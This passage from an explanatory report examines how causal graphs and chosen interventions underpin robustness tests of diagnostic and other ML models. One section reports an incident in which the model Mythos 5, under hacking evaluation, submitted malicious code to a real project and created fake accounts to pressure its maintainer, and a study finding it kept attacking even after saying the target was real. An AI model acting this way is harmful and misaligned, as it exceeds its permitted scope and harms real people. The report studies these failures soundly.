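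The finding concerns generators redrawing pictures, so it is only weak evidence of how a diagnostic model would perform. But it is a reason not to test one or two convenient interventions and assume the others would give the same results. Testing only the shadow would have made the generators seem more robust than they are.

### Which action counts as which intervention

Even a well-chosen set of interventions consists of changes to variables in a model, and a hospital has to work out which of its decisions correspond to those changes. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave an example of this difficulty in 2004. Suppose researchers treat total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. The total consists mainly of LDL, which raises the risk in their example, and HDL, which lowers it.

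A patient has 150 units of LDL cholesterol and 50 of HDL, for a total of 200. One drug would remove 30 units of LDL, and another would remove 30 units of HDL. Both would bring the total to 170, but if LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, the first drug would lower the patient's risk and the second would raise it. So the probability of heart disease given do(total cholesterol = 170) has no single value unless we specify how the total is lowered. A graph with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease would not show that the effect depends on this choice.

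A testing policy can be ambiguous in the same way. A hospital could test everybody by adding the test to the routine blood work at admission, or by asking doctors to request it for each patient. Either way, every record would contain an order for the test. But the results might arrive at different points in a patient's stay, so a model that uses them might perform differently.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, go further and ask how anyone can tell that an action was a particular intervention. The hospital example can illustrate their argument. An analyst draws an arrow from disease to order. According to this graph, imposing the test on everyone will leave the share of sick patients at 10%. The hospital advertises free tests, every patient gets one, and 15% turn out to be sick.

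The analyst can reply that the advertisements also attracted sicker people, so the hospital intervened on disease as well as on the order, and the analyst may well be right. But if an action counts as an intervention on the order alone only when the share of sick patients stays at 10%, no result could be evidence against the graph. The prediction that the share stays at 10% would be true by definition, so even someone who wrongly believed that test orders cause disease could accept it.

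Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If people interpret actions in this natural way, every causal model that fits the observational data is automatically correct about interventions too. They also prove that no interpretation can avoid this circularity and still meet four requirements that each seem reasonable. They examine five interpretations that avoid it but may not meet some of those requirements.

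People who rely on an interventional test need the interventions to be defined in advance. Suppose a company guarantees that its model will be wrong about at most 15% of patients under any change in testing policy. A hospital using the model changes its testing policy, and the error rate rises to 25%. The company can say that the change must have affected something besides testing, so the guarantee didn't apply. If nobody settled beforehand what counts as a change in testing policy, the hospital has no good way to refute this.

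A usable intervention set therefore needs concrete actions as well as a list of mechanisms. For instance, it should specify that adding a test to the admission panel counts as a change in testing policy and that an advertising campaign does not. Premise 1, as Xian and colleagues word it, requires only predefined interventions, so it understates what the tester has to do.

### Interventions inside an AI model

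Knowing what an intervention did is even harder when the variable lies inside an AI model. In causal probing, researchers edit a model's internal representation of some property and observe how the output changes. For instance, they might alter the part that seems to record whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then check whether the verb in the model's output changes form.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025) evaluates such edits by two standards. Completeness (C) is how thoroughly an edit transforms the representation of the target property, and selectivity (S) is how little it affects other properties. These correspond to the expectation that any intervention changes the intended variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The paper combines them into a reliability score, the harmonic mean 2CS/(C + S), which is low if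 either is low. An edit with a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0.2 would score 0.33, although the ordinary average is 0.6.

Among the methods tested, those that did more to change the target property also disturbed other properties more. Nonlinear methods were almost always more reliable than linear ones, but none of the methods avoided this trade-off. This creates a problem for robustness tests that use such edits. If the output changes after a thorough edit, the cause may be some other property that the edit disturbed, and if the output stays the same after a cautious edit, much of the target property may still be there.

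Testers can also try to change a model's internal state by changing the text it receives. A security incident in 2026 led to such an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

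One explanation is that a false belief led to the attack. The causal graph would then run from what the model had read, to its belief about the maintainer, to its behaviour, and correcting the belief should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation with no connection to the internet:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, from the moment before it submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that described real people as simulated.
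2. They made up to 16 further edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. One edit noted that the account was older than the exercise, and another that the attack would have consequences for real people.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary while another AI model simulated the responses to its actions. There were 25 runs for each number of edits they tried.
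4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

About four edits were enough to make the model answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. The model still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits in place.

The testers set the text rather than the model's belief, so the result does not show that the model knew its target was real and attacked anyway. The edits may have corrected the belief, in which case the belief was not what drove the attack. Or they may have changed only how the model answers questions, while it went on treating the maintainer as simulated whenever it worked on the task. The graph has the same three variables in both cases, but the intervention reached the middle one, the belief, only in the first.

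Some evidence suggests that any change in belief didn't last. In the runs with all 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their questions after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. New information doesn't seem to explain this. Järviniemi and colleagues had another AI model review what Mythos 5 had observed during these runs. The reviewing model found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one.

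The idea of a single belief may be too simple. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same experiment on other models and found that the gap between answers and behaviour depended partly on the wording of the question. Most of the models attacked in situations where they said that an attack would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them, including Mythos 5. In many of the runs in which a model attacked, it never mentioned possible harm to real people in its written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the training of Mythos 5 favoured conclusions that let it finish its task. They acknowledge that the answers and the reasoning are hard to verify because they come from the model under investigation.

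The testers also tried a stronger edit. On top of the other 16, they added a section telling the model that the maintainers were real outsiders and ordering it not to attack them and to reverse anything it had already done to them. The number of runs with an attack fell from 25 to 3, but the model may have stopped because of the order, without any change in what it believed about the maintainer. As in the cholesterol example, one label covers two different changes. The testers can accurately report that they edited a summary, but the experiment doesn't support the much stronger claim that they made the model believe its target was real.

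### Whether a search could find the interventions

One objection to premise 1 is that a computer could search for the damaging interventions, so nobody would need to choose them. This is partly right, because a tester doesn't have to list every intervention. In the face-image experiment, the optimiser found that the classifier was sensitive to baldness among older women, so nobody had to guess this beforehand.

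But people had built the space the optimiser searched by choosing the attributes, drawing the graph that connects them, and setting the shift function and the bound. Wang and colleagues' search for a lower bound changes only the tables of variables that the tester has named, and Subbaswamy and colleagues' method requires a user to choose which variables stay fixed and which may change. Widening the space to include everything would not help, because the search would then return the absurd policy again.

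AI models can now write the test situations themselves, which greatly expands the range of situations that can be tested. After the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated pipeline to produce 100 different simulated hacking challenges, which would have taken people a long time to write by hand. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and six of the eight models tested did so at least occasionally. This is good evidence that the incident was not a fluke. However, every scenario was a hacking challenge with an outsider to attack, because the researchers had set out to study that. They say they have no evidence about how far the results apply to other situations.

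A hospital could also build its intervention set from the changes that it and similar hospitals have gone through, and test the model on changes of the same kind and size. That would keep the set realistic and give the bound some basis in fact. Someone would still have to decide which past changes are relevant, and the set would contain nothing unprecedented. For example, a set built from the University of Michigan's records in 2019 would have included no patients with COVID-19.

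## What the causal graph contributes, and what an error in it costs

The result of a test depends on the chosen intervention and on what else that intervention would change. Ordinary hospital records often can't show those other changes.

### Three graphs for the same records

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, the same rates as in the simulation by Thams and colleagues. The order rule, which labels only tested patients as sick, is right about 73% of them. Now the hospital starts testing everyone. The rule labels every patient as sick, so its accuracy is simply the share of patients who are sick. At least three graphs fit the old records:

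- **Disease → test.** Doctors test people who look ill. Testing everyone makes nobody sicker, so half the patients are still sick and the accuracy falls to 50%.
- **Test → disease.** The test is an invasive procedure that can cause an infection, which is the disease in question. Of the patients who had the test, 73% are sick. If everyone has it, 73% of all patients will be sick, and the accuracy stays at 73%.
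- **A common cause only.** Half the patients are frail, though nobody records this. Of the frail patients, 84% are sick and doctors test 84%, without regard to who is sick. For the other patients, both figures are 16%. This also produces testing rates of 73% and 27%. Testing everyone leaves half the patients sick, so the accuracy falls to 50%.

More records of the same kind would not help us tell the three graphs apart, because they all predict the same numbers of sick and healthy patients with and without a test. We know from medicine, not from the records, that the second graph would be absurd for a blood test.

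Mistaking the third graph for the first makes no difference here, since both give 50%, but it would matter if a vaccine eliminated the disease. Under the first graph, doctors would test 27% of patients, the rate at which they always tested healthy people, and the rule would be wrong only about those patients. Under the third, doctors would still test frail patients at the old rate, so half of all patients would get a test and the rule would be wrong about that half.

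| Accuracy of the rule | Disease → test | Test → disease | Common cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| The hospital tests everyone | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| A vaccine eliminates the disease | 73% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who cares only about testing policy therefore has to rule out the second graph, but doesn't have to choose between the other two.

### Testing with part of the graph

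According to premise 2, an interventional test needs a causal graph that corresponds to the interventions. Wang and colleagues' method does need a complete network with all its probabilities, but Thams and colleagues' method needs only the mechanisms that shift, including the variables each one depends on.

Subbaswamy and colleagues don't ask for a graph at all. Their user sorts the variables into fixed ones, changeable ones and the rest, which splits the probability of a patient record into three factors:

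P(fixed) × P(changeable | fixed) × P(rest | fixed, changeable)

Only the middle factor may change. For a change in testing policy, age and disease could be fixed, the decision to order a test could change, and the test result would belong to the rest. The user also chooses a share of patients, such as 60%, and the method finds the 60% on whom the model does worst. It must keep 60% of each group defined by the fixed variables, so it can't lower the model's measured performance simply by selecting older or sicker people.

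In the hospital above, with disease fixed, the rule is wrong about the 27 in every 100 sick patients who have no test. To keep 60 of the 100, the method would take those 27 and 33 others, so the rule would be wrong about 45% of the sick patients kept, and likewise 45% of the healthy ones. Among the patients kept, doctors tested 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, so the selection resembles a hospital where testing has little to do with disease.

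Unlike the ordinary distance-based test, this approach shows that changes in testing don't affect the accuracy of the age rule from the earlier comparison. With age and disease fixed, the rule would misclassify about 11% of patients at any share, because it gets patients of the same age and disease status either all right or all wrong.

Real patients differ in too many ways to sort into a few types, so Subbaswamy and colleagues use machine learning to estimate the expected error for each combination of fixed and changeable variables. The estimate becomes much less certain as the share shrinks, because its variance grows with the inverse square of the share. An estimate for a 10% share needs very roughly a hundred times as many patients as an equally precise estimate for the whole sample. The method also can't estimate performance in situations that never occur in the data. For example, emergency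 department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care.

They tried the method on the sepsis model described earlier, which they had built from 278,947 emergency encounters. They fixed demographics and disease status, let test orders vary, and evaluated the model on 10,000 held-out patients. In the worst 39% of this sample, 23% of patients had a test, the same rate as at the second hospital. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for this subpopulation and well within the 95% confidence interval. At every subpopulation size they examined, the model was also more accurate than qSOFA, a simple score doctors commonly use to spot patients who are getting worse.

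The estimate matched the result at the second hospital, which is encouraging because, apart from the choice of share, it used only data from the first. But this was an easy check, because the model lost so little accuracy at the second hospital that a forecast of no change would also have been close.

### When a shift counts as an intervention

Even without a full graph, choosing the three groups takes causal knowledge. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a shift in P(order | fixed) is equivalent to a real change in testing policy if there are no unrecorded confounders and the fixed group consists of all the variables that the order does not affect, directly or indirectly. The user doesn't need to know how the fixed variables affect each other, which could save a lot of work in a hospital that records hundreds of them.

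If there are unrecorded confounders, the fixed group must contain the causal parents of the order, every variable connected to the order by a chain of unrecorded common causes, and the parents of those variables. Checking this takes fairly detailed knowledge of one region of the graph.

In the three-graph example, fixing the disease is correct under the first and third graphs but wrong under the second, where the order causes the disease. A tester who fixed the disease under the second graph would predict an accuracy of 50% when the true figure was 73%, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

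Thams and colleagues likewise note that their method can calculate a worst case for almost any way of factoring the data distribution into conditional probabilities, including ways that make no causal sense. The method therefore runs without a known graph, but the shift it finds may then be impossible. Their example changes the probability of an order given disease while keeping the probability of age given order and disease fixed.

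Suppose 60% of healthy patients who get a blood test are over 65, compared with 20% of those who don't. If doctors test 27% of healthy patients, about 31% of all healthy patients are over 65. If we then test everyone but keep the age distribution of tested patients the same, that share rises to 60%. Testing doesn't change patients' ages, so the tester would get a worst-case figure for a hospital that cannot exist.

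This can happen with real models too. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs of a diagnostic model vary, the 60% of patients on whom the model did worst had a substantially different age distribution from the full sample. When they let only the test orders vary, the age distribution stayed the same. A hospital that used the first analysis to assess a change in testing policy would have been partly measuring the effect of a change in patients' ages.

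Premise 2 is too strong if it means that a tester needs a complete graph. The tester needs to know only what affects the changing variable and what that variable affects. That is much less information, but the data alone don't provide it.

### The surgery estimator

Developers can also use the graph to build a model that doesn't depend on the mechanism they expect to change. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) call their version the surgery estimator in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*. Their example is a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from records of chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart risk, but the records don't include who smokes. Hospitals differ in how readily their doctors prescribe aspirin.

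An ordinary model would learn that aspirin is a sign of lung cancer, because aspirin is a sign of smoking. Removing aspirin from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because chest pain depends on aspirin as well as on cancer. How strongly chest pain indicates cancer therefore also changes with the prescribing policy. The model is certain to be stable only if it uses no inputs, in which case it gives every patient the same risk.

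The surgery estimator keeps both inputs but treats each patient's aspirin use as if somebody had set it. On the graph, this deletes the arrow from smoking to aspirin. The estimate becomes

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The developer calculates the right-hand side once for cancer and once for no cancer, then scales the two results so they add up to 1. Neither factor depends on who gets aspirin.

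Suppose 25% of patients smoke, and 28% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so 10% of all patients have it. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 5% of those without it have chest pain. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the estimated risk of cancer is (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 47%. This estimate is correct if the hospital prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking. If it prescribes aspirin to all smokers and nobody else, the true risk is 76%.

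An ordinary model trained at the first hospital would estimate the risk at 76% in both places. The surgery estimator would estimate it at 47% in both, which is right for the second hospital but far too low for the first. The estimator's stability is worth this loss of accuracy only if the prescribing policy is likely to change a lot.

The general method works in four steps:

1. The user draws the graph and marks the mechanisms that may differ between places.
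2. The method goes through every possible selection of the other variables as inputs.
3. For each selection, a standard algorithm checks whether ordinary data are enough to calculate the probability after the imagined intervention.
4. Of the versions that pass, the method keeps the one that predicts best on data held back from training.

If the graph is missing an arrow, the method can return an estimate that is supposedly stable but wrong. Suppose smoking also causes chest pain directly, so that only 1% of non-smokers on aspirin have chest pain if they don't have cancer. The 5% figure came from the first hospital, where everyone on aspirin smokes, so it is too high for the second hospital. The true risk there for a patient on aspirin with chest pain is 71%, but the estimate is still 47%. If the graph had included the arrow, the third step would have shown that these records are not enough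 to work out the effect of aspirin on pain, and the method would have fallen back on a risk of 10% for everyone.

In simulations based on this graph, the surgery estimator's error barely changed as Subbaswamy and colleagues varied the link between smoking and aspirin. Ordinary regression did better under conditions close to those of its training data and much worse under conditions far from them. In the later sepsis experiment, a model trained with the surgery estimator was also more stable than the ordinary one when test ordering changed. The difference was statistically significant for the worst 10% of patients and smaller subpopulations.

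The evidence is weaker where nobody knew the true graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using a graph they considered plausible, and tested each method on a season left out of the training data. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests and the highest in two. Anchor regression, which protects only against shifts up to a chosen size, had or tied for the lowest error in the other five. Either the graph was wrong or the seasons differed too little to justify protecting against shifts of any size, and the experiment can't show which.

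### Requiring success under every candidate graph

If several graphs are plausible, one option is to look for a result that holds under all of them. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) does this for recourse, advice on how people can reverse an algorithm's decision against them. In its example, a mortgage applicant could save more or pay off debt, but the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The cheapest action under each graph fails under the other, while changing both savings and debt works under both and costs only slightly more.

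The first algorithm takes a list of candidate graphs and fits a statistical model of the mechanisms for each one. It then searches for the action that requires the least effort among those that every fitted model predicts will succeed. The second accepts an action that succeeds under at least a chosen fraction of the graphs, such as 80%.

With three variables and six candidate graphs, the first algorithm found an action for 91% of people, and 99% of these actions worked in the simulation that had generated the data. With 20 variables in a chain and 20 candidate graphs, it found an action for only 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of these actions worked. The true graph was among the candidates, so the other 90 actions must have failed because the algorithm estimated mechanisms badly from 128 records.

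Relaxing the requirement to 80% of the graphs raised the number of people who got advice to 436, but the number of actions that worked fell to 184. All 436 actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted models. However, an action could meet the relaxed requirement while failing under four of the 20 graphs, and one of those four could be the true graph.

The harm from not knowing an arrow's direction also depends on which actions are possible. In simulated loan applications where applicants could change their savings directly, the first algorithm found an action for 94% of applicants with four candidate graphs and 92% with eight. When applicants couldn't change their savings directly, it found one for 20% with four graphs and 2% with eight. The second algorithm, which required only half the graphs to agree, still found one for about 20% of applicants with eight graphs.

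A robustness test could treat graphs the same way and report the worst case over all plausible graphs as well as all interventions. For the hospital that starts testing everyone, the result would be 50%. This would be too pessimistic if the second graph were true, but it would not make the model look more robust than it is.

However, someone still has to supply the candidate graphs. Li and colleagues assume that they have been given the right equivalence class, the set of graphs that fit the conditional independences in the data equally well. They also assume that there are no hidden confounders. If either assumption fails, the true graph may not be among the candidates, and success under every candidate then guarantees very little. The algorithms also have to check every graph in the class, and the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of arrows whose direction is unknown.

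### Averaging over graphs

Causal foundation models average over graphs instead of taking the worst case. These neural networks are trained on a huge number of synthetic datasets, each generated from a known causal model, to predict the effect of an intervention directly from data. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) generated data in which a treatment T affects an outcome Y, but the direction of the arrow cannot be determined from the data. When the network was not told the direction, it gave a half-and-half mixture of the predictions for T → Y and Y → T.

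For the hospital that tests everyone, the equivalent answer with the first two graphs weighted equally would be 61.5% accuracy. That is a reasonable summary of the uncertainty, but it is wrong under both graphs.

Reuter and colleagues therefore let the user enter whatever is known about each pair of variables: 1 if the first is a cause of the second, −1 if it is not, and 0 if nobody knows. Indirect causes count too, which is a big practical advantage over drawing a graph, because people can be confident that smoking causes cancer without knowing every biological step in between. The order of events fills in many entries, since a later event can't cause an earlier one. In the hospital example, one entry, that tests don't cause the disease, would be enough to get the right answer of 50%.

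In tests on complex synthetic data, complete information of this kind clearly improved the predictions. The benefit shrank as more of the entries were hidden. When all of them were hidden, the network no longer did significantly better on two of the three measures than one without this feature.

They also used four benchmarks that combine real and simulated data. The only causal information they gave the network was that no unrecorded confounder links the treatment and the outcome. With this information, the network's relative error in estimating the average effect of treatment fell from 0.67 to 0.49 on the first benchmark, from 0.46 to 0.17 on the second and from 0.99 to 0.70 on the third. On the fourth, where the numbers of treated and untreated people were very unequal, the error rose from 0.98 to 1.09, although the information helped once the researchers balanced the groups.

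These results show that a partial graph is useful if it is correct. Reuter and colleagues assume throughout that there are no hidden variables, which rules out the third graph in the hospital example. Their predictions also depend on how closely the synthetic training worlds resemble the real one.

*Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use a causal graph to choose which intervention to try next, such as a drug dose, and reports that the effect of graph errors on these methods is largely unexplored. Its stress tests kept the simulated system the same but added, removed or reversed arrows in the graph given to the methods. The ranking of the methods could change substantially. Even with the correct graph, a method that used no causal information remained competitive on several tasks.

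Huang and colleagues also distinguish between being unable to calculate an effect and calculating it from a wrong graph. A sound method can detect the first problem and start from a neutral assumption, but with a wrong graph it assigns high confidence to a biased estimate. The missing arrow in the lung cancer example caused the same kind of error.

### When the graph and interventional data are given

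Some methods assume that the causal information is already available. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) proposes a training method called RepLIn. Using it requires knowing which variable the intervention changes and what its causal parents are, but not how the parents affect each other. It also requires some data collected during the intervention.

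The problem appears in an artificial dataset shaped like a windmill. One hidden variable, A, determines which blade a point lies on, and another, B, determines its distance from the centre. Normally A causes B, and the two always match. An intervention sets B at random, so B no longer carries information about A. Of 40,000 training points, 400 came from the intervention.

A standard neural network identified A correctly for almost 100% of ordinary points but only 59% of points from the intervention. B was easier to read from the data, so the network apparently used it as a shortcut to A. Giving the 400 interventional points as much weight as all the others raised accuracy on them to 69% but lowered accuracy on ordinary points to 93%. RepLIn goes further by penalising the network if its features for the two variables remain statistically dependent in the interventional data, where A and B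 are independent. Sreekumar and Boddeti report that this made models more robust on synthetic data, face images and toxic text detection.

A hospital, however, would find the 400 points hard to get, because it would have to try the new testing policy on 400 patients. If it did, it could measure its model's accuracy under that policy to within about five percentage points, without a graph. The trial would also show whether 50% or 73% of patients were sick when everyone got the test. RepLIn is useful to developers who can experiment and want a better model, but it doesn't help a tester who has only ordinary records.

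### What a robust agent must have learned

Training a model to cope with every shift, without giving it a causal graph, would not avoid the need for causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, however it was trained.

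The theorem measures performance by regret, which is the best decision rule's expected score minus the agent's. The agent is told which shift has occurred and must adapt without new training. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 5 to it. If regret is zero under all these shifts, the agent's decisions determine the whole graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the score, directly or indirectly. If regret is small, they determine an approximation that may miss some weak arrows and whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

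The proof works by finding mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches. In the hospital example, suppose an agent is told that the hospital will test everyone and that a random share p of patients will then be cured, and must guess whether a patient is sick. Under the first graph, half the patients would be sick without the cure, so "healthy" is the better guess as soon as p is above zero. Under the second graph, 73% would be sick without the cure, so "sick" remains the better guess until p reaches about 32%. The value of p at which the agent's guess switches therefore shows which of these two graphs its decisions fit.

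The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decisions do not affect the variables that determine its score. A diagnosis can meet this condition, but a choice of treatment does not. A later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to tasks where decisions do have such effects.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so that there is something to adapt to.
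- The shifts cover every variable in the environment, including those the agent can't observe, and the list of variables includes all common causes.
- The probabilities are not one of the rare, finely balanced combinations in which a variable affects the outcome but never the best decision.

The third assumption is very demanding. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full graph. Their standard of robustness also differs from this report's. The age rule is interventionally robust to changes in testing, although it contains no information about what causes a test. It could still have high regret, because it does not use the test result even when every patient has one.

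The theorem also doesn't give testers an easy way to obtain a graph. In principle, they could question a robust agent about many shifts and reconstruct its causal model from the answers. But the reconstruction is guaranteed to match reality only if the agent's regret is low, and testers can't check that without already knowing what happens under those shifts.

For developers, the main consequence is a limit on what training can achieve. Richens and Everitt point out that learning to perform well under new conditions involves a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data can't distinguish disease → test from test → disease, no algorithm can reliably learn from that data alone how to respond to every change in testing and disease. The algorithm would also need assumptions or data from the changed hospitals, and in principle even unlabelled data might be enough. If a vaccine eliminated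 the disease and the testing rate fell from 50% to 27%, the hospital would have evidence that disease leads to testing, even without knowing which patients were sick.

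## Why the causal graph is often unavailable

The imagined vaccine would show the hospital which way one arrow points, but hospitals can't count on such an event for every uncertain arrow. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Premise 3, that a suitable graph isn't immediately available for every task, is therefore plausible. The reason a graph is missing matters a lot to a tester, because a doctor could supply some missing arrows in a minute, while others would stay unknown even if the hospital had ten times as many records.

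### Different graphs, identical records

*Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models* (Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from cell biology. The proteins Raf, MEK and ERK pass on a signal that makes cells grow. Raf activates MEK, which activates ERK. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each protein is active in half of all cells, MEK is in the same state as Raf in 90% of cells, and ERK matches MEK in 90%. Raf and ERK then match in 82% of cells (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so they are correlated overall. But they are independent given MEK. For example, among cells with active MEK, ERK is active in 90%, whether or not Raf is.

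Three graphs can produce exactly these numbers:

- Raf → MEK → ERK, a chain
- Raf ← MEK ← ERK, the same chain backwards
- Raf ← MEK → ERK, a fork

The remaining way to connect Raf and ERK through MEK is a collider, Raf → MEK ← ERK, which produces a different pattern of correlations. Raf and ERK would be independent overall but correlated among cells with active MEK. If either protein can activate MEK, and Raf is inactive in a cell where MEK is active, ERK probably activated it.

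The two chains and the fork imply the same independence, so they belong to one equivalence class. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) explain in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that two graphs are in the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. Of the 25 graphs with three variables, 21 share their class with at least one other graph. The exceptions are the graph without arrows and the three colliders.

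An experiment can tell the chain, the backward chain and the fork apart. With a drug that switches MEK off in every cell, the invented numbers become:

| Situation | Cells with active Raf | Cells with active ERK |
|---|---|---|
| No drug, any of the three graphs | 50% | 50% |
| Drug, chain | 50% | 10% |
| Drug, backward chain | 10% | 50% |
| Drug, fork | 10% | 10% |

The graph for the laboratory test has five arrows between age, disease, order and result. It is one of ten graphs that imply the same single independence, between age and result among patients with the same disease status and the same order status. Each of the five arrows is reversed in at least one of the other nine graphs, so this independence doesn't determine the direction of any arrow.

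Two undisputed facts are enough to settle all five. None of the other variables causes a patient's age, which leaves two graphs, and ordering a blood test doesn't cause the disease, which leaves one. More generally, Uhler and colleagues point out that if we already know the order in which variables can affect each other, we only need standard tests of whether each possible arrow has a strength of zero to find the graph.

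Equivalence classes are a bigger obstacle when neither time nor common sense fixes the order of the variables. For example, when two substances are measured in the same blood sample, neither measurement comes first and the biology may be unclear. Assumptions about the mechanisms can sometimes help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabCausal*, mention a method called LiNGAM, which can find the direction of every arrow if all effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. They warn that such methods can be sensitive to violations of their assumptions.

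### How an algorithm finds a graph, and what hidden causes do to it

Causal discovery means learning a causal graph from data. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the standard methods:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Delete the link between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others.
3. Look for cases where A and C are both linked to B but not to each other. If B was not in the set that made A and C independent, draw a collider, A → B ← C.
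4. Give other links a direction if the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider, and leave the rest without one.

The algorithm's output describes an equivalence class of causal graphs, provided that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. If unrecorded frailty leads to both test orders and disease, for example, conditioning on the recorded variables doesn't make the two independent, so the algorithm keeps a link between them even if neither causes the other.

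An extension called FCI allows for hidden common causes but leaves more of the graph undecided. It doesn't remove the underlying problem. *Ten quick tips for causal analysis of biomedical omics data* (Svinin, Loo and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can verify from the observed data that there is no unmeasured confounding. Someone who knows the hospital has to say whether doctors respond to things they don't write down, and for test orders they almost certainly do.

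### Effects that cancel out

The PC algorithm also relies on faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences except those that the graph implies. The usual way to break it is with effects that cancel. Uhler and colleagues analyse a linear model in which X₁ affects X₃ both directly and through X₂. The covariance between X₁ and X₃ is

cov(X₁, X₃) = a₁₃ + a₁₂ × a₂₃

where each a is the strength of one arrow. For an invented example, let X₁ be the dose of a drug, X₂ blood pressure and X₃ the risk of a stroke. The drug lowers the risk directly (a₁₃ = −0.3), but it also raises blood pressure (a₁₂ = 0.5), which raises the risk (a₂₃ = 0.6). The total is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so dose and risk are uncorrelated.

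The PC algorithm would delete the link between the drug and stroke risk in step 2. In step 3, it would draw a collider at blood pressure, which would mean that stroke risk causes high blood pressure. If the hospital started keeping everyone's blood pressure steady, the drug would begin to lower stroke risk, which nobody would expect from the algorithm's graph.

*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) describes the common defence of faithfulness, which is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In standard statistical models, the combinations of arrow strengths that cancel exactly make up a zero share of all possible combinations.

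The laboratory example shows that record-keeping can break faithfulness without any coincidence. A patient has a result if and only if a doctor ordered the test, so the result field shows whether the test was ordered. Given that field, age and disease add no information about the order. The PC algorithm would therefore delete the arrows from age and disease to the order, which describe the testing policy. An analyst who notices this can leave out the result field, but the problem would be easy to miss among hundreds of fields.

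Cancellation also arises systematically in biology, because bodies and cells actively keep many quantities stable. Even without exact cancellation, an effect can be too close to zero to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, a measured correlation of 0.01 is statistically different from zero only with about 38,000 records. A measured correlation of 0.001 needs about 3.8 million, more than five times the number of patients in the study of Boston hospitals by Agniel and colleagues.

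To estimate how often such near-cancellations occur, Uhler and colleagues generated random graphs with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, and drew the strength of every arrow at random between −1 and 1. They looked for pairs of variables that should be correlated according to the graph, possibly after adjusting for other variables, but were nearly independent. About 90% of the graphs had at least one such correlation below 0.01, and about 70% had one below 0.001.

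The shape of the graph makes a big difference. For ten variables and a threshold of 0.01, the formulas that Uhler and colleagues derive give these minimum shares of problematic cases:

| Shape of the links, ignoring direction | Share with a near-cancellation |
|---|---|
| A tree, with only one route between any two variables | at least 9% |
| A single ring | at least 37% |
| Two variables that are each linked to the other eight | more than 99.9% |

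More routes between two variables create more chances for effects to cancel. Ruling out weak arrows helped a lot for trees but hardly at all for the third shape, so even strong causes can go undetected.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because they count a graph as problematic if even one correlation is too small, and the PC algorithm doesn't need every correlation. But the share fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only correlations between directly linked variables and limited how many other variables they adjusted for. It is harder to say whether arrow strengths in nature resemble random draws between −1 and 1. If weak effects are more common than such draws would produce, the problem is worse.

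### Why no independence test works for every dataset

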